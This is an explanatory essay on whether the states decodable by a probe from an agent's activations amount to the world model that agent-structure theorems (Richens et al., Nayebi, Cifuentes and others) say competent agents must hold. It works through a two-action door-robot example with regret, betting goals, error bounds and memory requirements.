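# Does Information Decodable by a Probe Count as the World Model That Agent-Structure Theorems Require?

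## Agents, activations and probes: the basic terms

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a robot that fetches cups and a program that plays Breakout. Many of today's agents are neural networks that learned their behaviour from examples or from trial and error, without anyone writing a description of the world into them. Researchers have two ways of studying whether such a network has acquired a description anyway, which they call a "world model". Theorists prove that any agent which reliably achieves enough different goals must carry information about how its environment works. This kind of conclusion about what is inside an agent, inferred from how well it performs, is called a structural prediction. Experimenters record the numbers the network computes and train a small model, called a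 probe, to predict facts about the world from those numbers.

Suppose a robot reliably rearranges the objects on a table in whatever way its user asks, and a probe can read the position of every object from the robot's internal numbers. Has the probe found the world model that the theorem requires the robot to have?

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written commands into movements of a robot arm. The probes predicted whether one object was on or behind another and whether a container was open, with accuracy above 0.90 in most layers of the network. That score is somewhat inflated because, as Lu and colleagues point out, the ten tasks kept nearly all the objects in the same places, so most of the relations hardly varied. But even a perfect score on harder scenes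 would not settle the question, because the theorem and the probe may concern different things.

### States, actions and dynamics

The state of an environment is a description of it at one moment, complete enough to predict what can happen next. An action is something the agent can do in the environment. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to next state s′, for every s, a and s′.

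The example throughout is a robot standing in front of a door that is either open or shut. The robot has two actions, push and pull.

| State now | Action | Chance that the door is open next | Chance that it is shut next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Push | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Open | Push | 1 | 0 |
| Open | Pull | 0 | 1 |
| Shut | Pull | 0 | 1 |

These four rows are the entire transition function. Robotics courses use nearly the same door example. In Cornell's *Motion models* lecture, a push opens a closed door with probability 0.8, and the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03* includes a similar exercise based on the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics*.

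The robot has a pull action because, without it, a door that had once opened would stay open and the robot would never face a shut door again. The theorems exclude environments like that. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an agent can get from every state to every other by some sequence of actions, and that the transition probabilities stay fixed over time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps both assumptions and illustrates them with a small environment of five positions, where moves to the left and right sometimes fail.

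"The door is open" is a fact about the state, which can change from one moment to the next. "Pushing works 70% of the time" is a fact about the dynamics, and it holds whether the door is currently open or shut. Neither fact can be inferred from the other. Suppose the robot has time for one attempt at getting through, and can either push the shut door or try a side corridor that is clear 60% of the time. Pushing is the better choice if it works 70% of the time, but not if it works only 50% of the time. So to choose well, the robot needs to know how often pushing works as well as that the door is shut.

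Researchers use the phrase "world model" for both kinds of fact, the current state and the dynamics, so two of them could agree on every measurement of a robot and still disagree about whether it has one. Richens and colleagues mean the dynamics. Their world model is an approximation P̂ of the transition function whose error |P̂ − P| is at most some bound ε. With ε = 0.05, a model that estimates the chance of a successful push at 0.66 would pass, and one that estimates it at 0.5 would not. They explicitly distinguish this from representations of the state alone. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes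 models used to understand the present situation from models used to predict what follows. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds that some researchers count even a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

### Policies, goals and regret

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed and its current goal. The rule may be deterministic or may assign probabilities to several actions. An agent is goal-conditioned if its goal is one of the inputs, so that a new goal can change what it does in the same circumstances. For example, a goal-conditioned robot facing a shut door pushes if its goal is to open the door and pulls if its goal is to keep it shut.

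A policy describes only behaviour. Two networks have the same policy if they would act the same way in every circumstance, even if their internals are quite different.

Regret measures how far an agent's success falls short of the best achievable success on the same task. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, writes it as

δ = 1 − V / V*,

where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability that any policy could reach. Take the goal of getting a shut door open within two actions. The best policy is to push, and to push again if the door sticks, which succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. A robot that wastes its first action on a pull and then pushes succeeds with probability 0.7, so its regret is 1 − 0.7/0.91, or about 0.23. The best robot fails nine times in a hundred and still has a regret of zero, since nobody could have done better.

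Each of these theorems has a competence premise, which is the assumption that the agent has low regret on a stated family of goals. Richens and colleagues use a stronger form, requiring the agent to reach at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success on every goal in the family, whereas Nayebi uses a weaker form, requiring low regret only on average. The conclusions that follow about the agent's choices and memory depend on which form is used.

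It also depends on what the agent can see. Under full observability the agent perceives the state itself. Under partial observability it gets only clues. Give the robot the unreliable sensor from the Cornell lecture, which detects an open door with probability 0.6 and a closed one with probability 0.8, and suppose that open and shut are equally likely at the start. A single reading of "open" raises the probability that the door really is open to

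(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

If the robot pushes before it takes the reading, the probability after the same reading is about 0.94, because the push has probably opened the door already. The latest observation is the same in both cases, but the history, the sequence of observations and actions so far, is different. A robot that keeps no trace of its history cannot distinguish the two cases.

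### What a probe does

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with each input, unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training. Networks compute in layers, each with its own activations. For example, Lu and colleagues recorded vectors of 4,096 numbers at 33 successive depths of OpenVLA.

To build a probe for the door, a researcher lets the robot run and saves two things at each step: the activations h of some layer, and a label for whether the door was in fact open. The researcher then fits a function that predicts the label from h. In a linear probe the prediction is

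p = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of "open". Fitting adjusts w and b and leaves the network itself frozen. The score that counts is the one on recordings the probe did not train on. Lu and colleagues kept whole episodes apart for this purpose, since two neighbouring frames of the same episode are nearly identical, and a probe that had trained on one could hardly miss the other.

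A fact is decodable if a probe of a stated type can predict it from the activations, and linearly decodable if a linear probe can. More elaborate probes are small neural networks. A probe is the researcher's tool. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises, it is not part of the agent and does not affect the agent's behaviour.

### Four claims about a decoded fact

When a probe correctly decodes that the door is open, saying that the robot's network "represents" the door could mean at least four things: that the information is present in the activations, that a simple probe can read it, that the network computed it, or that the agent's decisions depend on it.

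Presence is the weakest. It means that some function, however complicated, could recover the fact from the activations. If a layer only shuffles the pixels of the camera image by a fixed rule, nobody could make out a door in the result, but undoing the shuffle would restore the picture, so the fact is present. If the camera points at the ceiling and the robot has no other clue, the fact is absent. Presence often requires only that the network has not discarded what its input contained. Li and colleagues remark that a finding of this kind is largely about the data.

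Whether a fact can be read from a network's activations depends on the probe. Suppose two activations each take the value +1 or −1, and the door is open exactly when they are equal. Their product is +1 when the door is open and −1 when it is shut, so the information is present, but no linear probe gets all four combinations right. If the network instead had one activation that was high for an open door and low for a shut one, a linear probe could read the door's state from that activation alone.

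The gap occurs in real networks. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed DIAMOND, a learned simulator of Atari games that is not an agent, since it predicts the next frame but chooses no actions. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the horizontal position of the ball in Breakout scored an R² of −0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A small neural network probing the same layer scored 0.91. A failed linear probe is thus poor evidence that the information is missing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists that inference among the improper uses of probing. A powerful probe, however, may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, and researchers use control tasks to check for this. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of agents trained by reward,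 defines "recovers the state" narrowly, to mean that the state is linearly recoverable from the policy's features, "and nothing more".

A probe can also succeed on information that the network merely passed along. If a switch on the door frame sends the robot a 1 when the door is open and a 0 when it is shut, a network that only copies this number forward will give a linear probe a perfect score without inferring anything. But if there is no switch, and the robot turns its back on the door after pushing it and feeling it give way, no current input shows the door's state. The network then has to infer from what happened earlier that the door is open.

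Li and colleagues use this contrast as a test: they call a world model "learned" only if no function of the same simple type as the probe can read it directly from the input. Zhang's results on Breakout include one variable that fails this test and one that passes. A linear probe on the raw pixels finds the player's paddle almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99, so finding the paddle in a simulator's activations doesn't show that the simulator computed anything. For the ball's horizontal position, the R² is −1.31 from the raw pixels and 0.85 from the activations of a second simulator, IRIS, so something in IRIS computed the position. The component that first compresses the image into a few symbols already reaches 0.83, and the much larger network after it adds only 0.02.

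Finally, the agent's decisions may or may not depend on the fact. A robot can be perfectly competent even if its decisions don't depend on the state of the door. If its only goal is to have the door open, pushing is the best action in both states, so a policy of always pushing has zero regret. The network may still register the door's state accurately in one group of activations while the part that selects the action reads from another, a split that Li and colleagues describe. If the goal is instead to reverse the door's position, the robot has to push when the door is shut and pull when it is open, so its choice must depend on the state. The robot can also use the state without computing it, since the signal from the switch in the door frame, copied unchanged through the network, could determine every action.

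*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared what probes can decode from robot policies with what the policies act on. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object within the robot's reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet linear probes on two of these policies recovered the newly named object almost perfectly. Because the instruction names the object, the activations may hold little more than a copy of that name. The policies did respond to language, since replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence usually lowered their success, sometimes drastically. The experiment shows only that the identity of the requested object was decodable and seldom determined which object the robot reached for. Jiang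 and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism.

An intervention tests more directly whether a network uses information. The researcher alters the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an intervention on a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many features of each puzzle from the network's activations, but deleting the directions the probes had found affected performance only weakly, about as much as random controls did.

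## What can be recovered from a competent agent's choices

Theorists start with an agent's behaviour instead of examining its network. Richens and colleagues treat the agent as a black box that receives a goal and a history and returns an action. They prove that if the agent is competent enough, one can calculate its environment's transition function from its actions alone, to within a known error.

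The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. It also assumes that the agent fully observes the state and follows a deterministic policy.

### Goals that work as bets

A basic goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues build larger goals by putting basic ones in sequence, so that a robot must, for example, push a shut door and then see it open. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. They also offer sequences as alternatives, any one of which is enough. In their example, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine or fetch an engineer.

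A single choice by a competent agent shows only which alternative is more likely to succeed. If the robot pushes the door instead of trying the side corridor, an observer learns that pushing is the better option, but not how often it works. To get a number, Richens and colleagues make the agent bet on how often one transition will happen in repeated attempts.

In the door example, the robot has to push the shut door ten times, and it must first commit to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. It commits with its first move, which doesn't count as one of the ten attempts. A push means "at most k" and a pull means "more than k". After each success the robot pulls the door shut and tries again, and after each failure it pushes again. Since it can always get back to a shut door, only luck and the first move affect whether it gets the result it committed to.

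The number of openings in ten attempts, X, follows the binomial distribution with success probability 0.7. Near the middle of the range, the chances of winning are:

| k | "At most k" wins | "More than k" wins | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | More than k |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most k |
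| 9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | At most k |

A robot with zero regret therefore bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 6 and on "at most k" from 7 upwards. An observer who sets it all eleven goals sees the switch at 7, the median number of openings. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues subtracts a half from 7 and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65, compared with the true value of 0.7. Any door that opens between about 64.5% and 74.1% of the time would produce the same eleven bets, so an estimate from ten attempts cannot be much more precise.

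An imperfect robot's choices can give the same estimate as a perfect robot's. A wrong bet at k = 7 lowers the robot's chance of winning from 0.62 to 0.38, which is a regret of 0.38. The regret is 0.46 for a wrong bet at k = 6 and more than 0.8 for one at any other k. A robot whose failure rate is below 0.38 on each of these goals therefore can't make any wrong bets.

Competence also ties the estimate to the real door, because an agent with a badly wrong model loses bets it should win. Suppose a robot acts as if pushing worked half the time. It switches at k = 5, and the estimate comes out at 0.45. But at k = 5 this robot bets on a result with a 15% chance when the alternative has an 85% chance, so its regret is 0.82.

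### The error bound

If the agent's failure rate, meaning its worst regret, is at most δ on all composite goals up to depth n, then for every transition the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In this formula, n is the depth of the goal, not the number of attempts. Each attempt contains two sub-goals, pushing the shut door and getting the stated outcome, and the opening move adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For a perfect robot, the bound is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.145. The actual error of 0.05 is well below that.

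To derive the theorem, let N be the number of attempts and k* the first k at which the agent bets on "at most k". An agent with failure rate δ makes that bet only if P(X ≤ k*) is at least (1 − δ) times P(X > k*). At k* − 1 it made the opposite bet, which it does only if P(X ≥ k*) is at least (1 − δ) times P(X < k*). The probabilities in each pair add up to 1, so P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). With δ = 0 this bound is one half, so k* is a median. With a larger δ, k* can be further from the median, but not far into either tail. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, puts k* within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average NP. Dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem.

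The bound on the error shrinks as the goals get longer, even for agents that usually fail. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 for the door requires goals with 84 attempts if the robot's failure rate is 0, 168 if it is 0.5, and 840 if it is 0.9. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent with a failure rate below 1 on sufficiently long goals must have learned an accurate model.

Few imperfect agents may fit that description. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose actions based only on the current state and goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any allowed failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently deep goal on which the agent exceeds it. So one cannot hold δ fixed for an imperfect agent of this type while n grows without bound.

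The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a push opened the door only once in a hundred attempts, the bound at depth 21 would be 0.031, about three times the probability, so a competent agent could treat the event as impossible.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The result depends on the depth of the agent's goals. In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that when every goal concerns only the next step, even a perfect agent's choices give no information about the size of any transition probability.

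If the goal is to have the shut door open at the next step, the robot pushes. This is the right choice whether pushing works 70% of the time or 1%, because pulling never opens the door. The general proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever those effects are, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of a given probability. An agent that handles a thousand different one-step commands perfectly may therefore have no model of the dynamics, and finding none with a probe would not contradict the theorem.

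### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then gave the agents a simpler kind of bet, a choice between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures.

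At every depth tested, agents at every level of training failed completely on some goals. Their worst-case regret was therefore 1, where the theorem's bound gives no guarantee, but the extraction still worked. For the agents with the most training, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. Across agents, Richens and colleagues found that the error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is now the greatest depth at which the agent kept its average regret to 0.04 or less. For the agents with the least training, deeper goals reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155, because querying an agent cannot recover what it has not learned.

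These agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used the estimates to plan. The extraction algorithm used only the agents' choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the algorithm. But the agents were already known to have models, so the experiment leaves open what we could learn by asking the same questions of a network that wasn't built with one.

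### Weaker assumptions about competence

The experiment suggests that an agent needs to be competent only on average, and Nayebi proves a theorem to that effect. His agents may also randomise. Let q_k be the probability that the agent bets on "at most k". With N attempts, his estimate is

P̂ = (1/N) × [ (1 − q_0) + (1 − q_1) + … + (1 − q_N) − ½ ],

cut off at 0 and 1. For the perfect robot at the door, seven of the eleven terms are 1 and four are 0, which gives 0.65 again. If the robot wavered at k = 7 and bet on "more than 7" in 40% of cases, the estimate would be 0.69. That is closer to the truth, but only by luck.

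Nayebi's argument turns on how much a wrong bet costs. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + g and the agent bets the wrong way with probability w, its regret is 4gw/(1 + 2g). Wavering over a close call is cheap, and wavering over a clear one is expensive. So an agent with low average regret must get most of the clear cases right. For any γ between 0 and ½, which serves as the dividing line between close and clear, the error averaged over all transitions is at most

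t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N,

where δ̄ is the average regret, t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.25, an average regret of 0.05 and 10,000 attempts, the first term is 0.017 and the second is 0.075. More attempts shrink only the first term. This limit follows from the weaker assumption, since an agent can have low average regret across a building with a hundred doors and know nothing about one of them. Nayebi's theorem thus supports the prediction that the agent has a fairly good model overall, but gives little reason to expect it to know about any particular door.

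Lu, Wu and colleagues apply the guarantee to single transitions instead. They test an agent only on goals whose best achievable success depends on one transition probability, and ask it to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With ten attempts at the door, a perfect robot switches at r = 7. Their formula estimates the transition probability as (7 + ½)/11, or about 0.68, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.045. For an imperfect agent, the error bound has another term proportional to δ, which deeper goals do not remove. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it suits a tester who already knows that probability.

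In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) restrict the claim to actions that the agent can carry out with the intended result, which they call affordances. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm next to it, but not for an arm on the other side of the room. They prove that a competent agent's policy encodes a model of the transitions for these actions, with a typical error that again shrinks as n^(−1/2), but their result does not cover other actions.

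Khetarpal and colleagues also report an experiment, but it concerns a different claim. They prompted a language model to list the feasible actions and predict their results, then used the predictions to plan how to arrange blocks on a table. Searching only the feasible actions worked better than searching all of them. They obtained the partial model by prompting the language model rather than by extracting it from a competent agent's choices.

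### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes extends the worst-case theorem to agents that randomise, provided that the failure rate is below ½. The limit is there because an agent that tosses a coin before every bet wins at least half as often as the best agent could, even though its choices carry no information.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With ten attempts there are 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, and the goals in the original proof divide all of them between the two bets. Each of his goals uses only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, much as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. At the door, three openings in a row have probability 0.343, one failure has probability 0.3, and four openings in a row have probability 0.24. A perfect deterministic robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure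 to four openings. Those two choices show that the probability of the door opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

His theorem still holds under partial observability, when the agent sees only unreliable clues about the state, and even when every state looks the same. For example, a robot with no sensors that pushes and pulls a door at random will eventually have pushed it ten times while it was shut, and these goals set no time limit. The only decision that requires knowledge is the opening bet, which the robot must make as if it knew how often pushing works. It never needs to know whether the door is open.

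Cifuentes points out that the theorem depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state, so that an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that could not distinguish any states could be optimal without knowing the underlying dynamics. He suspects that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

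In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead recover a model of the observation dynamics, meaning what the agent will see next. They study partial observability using POMDPs, the standard mathematical model of an environment with hidden states. They assume that the environment can restart, so that an observer can recreate a history and query the agent again from the same point, but the resets need only be approximate.

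For the robot with the unreliable door sensor, the two extensions lead to different predictions. Cifuentes's theorem concerns how often a push opens the door, and Goyal and Yadav's concerns how often the sensor reads "open" after a push. A researcher would have to label the data differently to test each prediction with a probe.

### When the environment itself changes

The agents discussed so far face new goals in an unchanging environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) earlier studied an agent with one fixed objective whose environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment, and must assess the patients' risk without trial and error.

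Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities. The environment changes through interventions on one or more variables, and the agent learns which intervention has taken place before it chooses a policy. They prove that, except in finely balanced special cases, the optimal policies for all such interventions determine the diagram and the probabilities for every variable that affects the objective. To recover these, they mix two interventions in varying proportions and look for the proportion at which the agent's decision switches. If the agent's policies fall somewhat short of optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly off and the weakest causal links may be missing.

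Adapting to changes in the environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the hall light is on exactly when the door is open. A robot pursuing goals in this hall needs to know only that the two change together. If an electrician is about to disconnect the light, the robot also needs to know whether the door controls the light or the light controls the door. Richens and colleagues show that the transition function is not enough to answer this kind of question, so an agent may satisfy their 2025 theorem without having the causal model that the 2024 theorem requires.

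The 2024 result applies only to agents that can cope with a very large set of changes, including changes to variables they cannot observe. The proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, such as making a diagnosis. It doesn't cover a robot that opens doors, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions whose effects pass through the environment.

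### What a single objective reveals

Many trained agents have a single, fixed objective. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They assume that the agent sees the state, follows a deterministic policy that depends only on that state, and maximises a reward that is not the same in every state. The observer initially regards all transition functions as equally likely. Learning the optimal policy then gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

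The door environment has two states and two actions, so the answer is 2 bits. If the robot is rewarded for having the door open, its policy is to push in both states. From this the observer learns that pushing is more likely than pulling to open a shut door, and more likely to keep an open door open. Each fact rules out half of the possible environments. The observer still doesn't know the probabilities, since pushing might open the shut door 70% of the time or 7%.

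The proof uses symmetry. There are m^n possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of m^n.

The environment in the extraction experiment has 20 states and 5 actions, so the optimal policy for one reward would carry about 46 bits. The transition function of a general environment of that size consists of 1,900 independent numbers. Even perfect performance on one task is therefore much weaker evidence of a full model of the dynamics than the ability to handle many long goals. Harwood and colleagues state that their result concerns only the amount of information, not its form.

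### Where the recovered model is

All these methods recover what is best described as a policy-encoded model, meaning a transition function that someone can compute from the agent's choices, wherever and however the agent stores it. The definition doesn't specify anything about the agent's internals because the theorems don't either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the causal theorem of 2024 leaves open how, or even whether, the agent represents the model.

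The theorems require so little that a lookup table can satisfy them. Suppose a robot's entire program is a short list of rules. It starts with a pull if k is between 0 and 6, and with a push if k is between 7 and 10. After that, it pushes the door whenever it is shut and pulls it whenever it is open. This robot makes the same eleven bets as a perfect planner, so the extraction returns 0.65 for both. But no entry in the list represents the chance that a push will work, and the robot cannot predict the result of a push. The list is useless for a new problem, such as choosing between the door and a corridor that is clear 60% of the time. A longer list, with an entry for every goal and history in the family, would meet the competence premise in full.

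Richens and colleagues say that learning such a policy is informationally equivalent to learning a world model. They are right, and the table is an example. Whoever wrote it needed evidence about the door, and that evidence can be recovered from its entries. The agent does "contain" a world model in this sense, as they conclude, but they add that they have not shown that the agent uses it for planning.

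Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network of limited size that did well on all of them could hardly store a separate answer to each. It would presumably compute its answers from something more compact, which is a good reason to look for a model inside it. But this argument relies on assumptions about storage and training that are not part of the theorems. It is also much weaker when researchers test an agent only on the goals that the proof uses. For the door, there are eight transitions with eleven bets each, or 88 answers in all, which any network could memorise.

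The extraction also combines an agent's choices across many runs, whereas a probe reads the activations of one run at a time. No single run has to contain the model, even though Richens and colleagues reason that a competent network must encode it in its activations because its actions are a function of them. When k = 2, the activations only have to determine one opening move, a pull, which is right for any door that opens more than about a quarter of the time. An observer gets the estimate of 0.65 only by combining the opening moves from eleven runs with eleven different goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* similarly describes the theorems as recovering the model by querying a mapping from tasks to policies at different inputs. A network might well compute a number like 0.7 before each bet, and a probe could then find it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will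 compute one.

Richens and colleagues compare the two methods. Their algorithm needs no access to the network's internals, so it works on models whose weights are secret. It also needs no labelled examples, which removes the doubt over whether the knowledge lies in the agent or in the probe. But it requires an observer who knows what the agent is trying to achieve. As *Math for AI safety* explains, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model, and without further assumptions no method can recover both from behaviour alone. If the robot preferred to keep the door shut and the observer didn't know this, the observer would infer the wrong probability from its bets.

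The algorithm can also miss information that a probe would find. A robot may have accurate estimates of how the door behaves but a faulty planner that uses them to make bad choices. The algorithm then recovers a poor model, while a probe on the part of the network that holds the estimates could still read them accurately.

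## What competence requires of memory and internal structure

A robot that sees the whole state at every step can act well without remembering anything, but one that gets only partial information about the state has to remember things from earlier steps. Theorems about what an agent must remember constrain its internal structure more directly than theorems about its choices do.

### Histories that call for different bets

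Nayebi writes an agent's memory as M = f(h), where h is the history so far and f is any rule that turns a history into an internal state. The policy may use the history only through M, so if two histories leave the agent with the same memory and its goal is the same, it acts the same way after both. In a recurrent network, the memory is the list of numbers that the network passes from each step to the next.

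The goals are again bets, this time on what the agent will observe. Each bet specifies some actions and a possible result, such as "push, and the door moves". The agent answers yes or no, the actions take place, and the agent wins if its answer was right. The answer has no effect on the environment.

Suppose the robot works in the dark and can feel only whether the door moves. A push moves a shut door 70% of the time, a pull always moves an open door, and nothing else moves it. Compare two histories:

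- The robot pushed and felt the door move, then pushed again and felt nothing. The door is open, so another push cannot move it.
- The robot pulled and felt nothing. The door is shut, so a push will move it with probability 0.7.

Both histories end with the same observation, but the best answer to "will the next push move the door?" is no after the two pushes and yes after the pull.

Suppose the robot's memory is the same in both cases, so it answers yes with the same probability, q, in both. After the two pushes, its regret is q, because every yes loses. After the pull, its regret is 0.57(1 − q), because a no wins with probability 0.3 and a yes would win with probability 0.7. The average of the two regrets is lowest, at 0.29, when the robot always answers no. A robot that remembers whether the door is open can have zero regret.

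Nayebi proves this for any environment with finitely many hidden states. Take pairs of histories with the same last observation, and call a bet decisive for a pair if it wins with probability at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. If an evaluator draws pairs and bets at random, and in a fraction u of the draws the bet is decisive and the agent's memory is the same after both histories, then the agent's average regret is at least

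u × c/2, with c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) as before.

In the dark hallway, γ is 0.2 and c/2 is 0.29, so a robot with an average regret of 0.05 can confuse such pairs in at most 17.5% of the draws.

The theorem is weak when the wrong choice on every bet is only slightly worse than the right one. For example, the robot might have the unreliable door sensor from the Cornell lecture instead of a sense of touch. The chance that the sensor reads "open" after the next push is 0.6 if the door is open now and 0.48 if it is shut. Confusing the two states leads to an average regret of only 0.04 on that bet. The theorem also doesn't require the robot to remember details that don't affect its bets, such as whether the door gave way on the first push or the third.

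### Probabilities that single bets cannot reveal

An agent can give the best answer to every bet without anyone being able to infer from those answers what probabilities it assigns. Nayebi proves this with a small counterexample, which can be restated with a robot and a door. The door is bolted open or shut, so the robot can't move it, and a curtain hides it until after the first step. The door is open with probability 0.6 in one building and 0.9 in another. Whatever the robot does, it will see the door either open at every later step or shut at every later step. In both buildings, the best answer to any bet is yes if an open door would make the bet come true, and no otherwise. Perfect robots in the two buildings therefore give identical answers to every bet, although their correct predictions differ.

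To recover the probabilities, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Take ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. In the first building, a perfect robot prefers to bet on the open door against the six lotteries up to 55%. In the other building it prefers the door against the nine lotteries up to 85%. The share of lotteries the robot turns down is the estimate, which gives 0.6 and 0.9. With K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

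2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

For a perfect robot and ten lotteries, this limits the typical error to 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the limit to 0.15. If the predictions also change linearly with each new action and observation, Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the rule for these changes.

Unlike the bets in "What can be recovered from a competent agent's choices", these bets constrain a single moment of a single run. The memory depends only on the history, so the robot must use the same memory for every lottery it might face. The probability must then be computable from that memory together with the rule that turns memory and goal into a choice.

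But the memory may contain only part of what goes into that computation. In the dark hallway, the memory has to record that the door is shut. The fact that pushing works 70% of the time never changes, so the network's fixed weights can encode it. A probe trained on the memory would then find the state of the door but nothing about the dynamics.

### When the dynamics vary

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* deals with agents whose memory must store facts about the dynamics. Suppose the robot works in several buildings. The doors open by pushing in some buildings and by pulling in others, but they look alike, and nobody tells the robot which building it is in. The paper calls each version of the dynamics a domain.

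Its first theorem covers any pair of domains that require different actions in the same state for the same goal. Let Δ be the least value an agent loses by taking a wrong action there, and let ε be the most its overall value falls short of the best achievable in any domain. If the agent is certain to reach that state, and delay costs nothing, then the memories it has on arrival in the two domains differ by at least

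1 − 2ε/Δ.

The difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The guarantee is weaker if the agent may not reach the state, or if later rewards count for less.

If the two domains are equally common and this distance is D, the best possible probe of the memory identifies the domain correctly with probability (1 + D)/2. With Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, D is at least 0.8, so that probe is right at least 90% of the time.

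The second theorem concerns the transition probabilities themselves. It also assumes that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of one-step test goals, such as "have the door open at the next step". Competence on ordinary goals doesn't imply this. Given the assumption, a decoder exists that takes the memory and an action and returns approximately correct probabilities for the next state.

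The paper illustrates both theorems in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's goal is the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The researchers trained agents with different kinds of memory, eight of each. They then fitted a linear probe to predict, from the activations at the fork, whether the controls were swapped. They also trained a small neural network to predict the next cell from the activations and the action.

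| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy after trying an arm | Error in predicting the next cell from the fork | Error when ignoring the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Record of the last three observations | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
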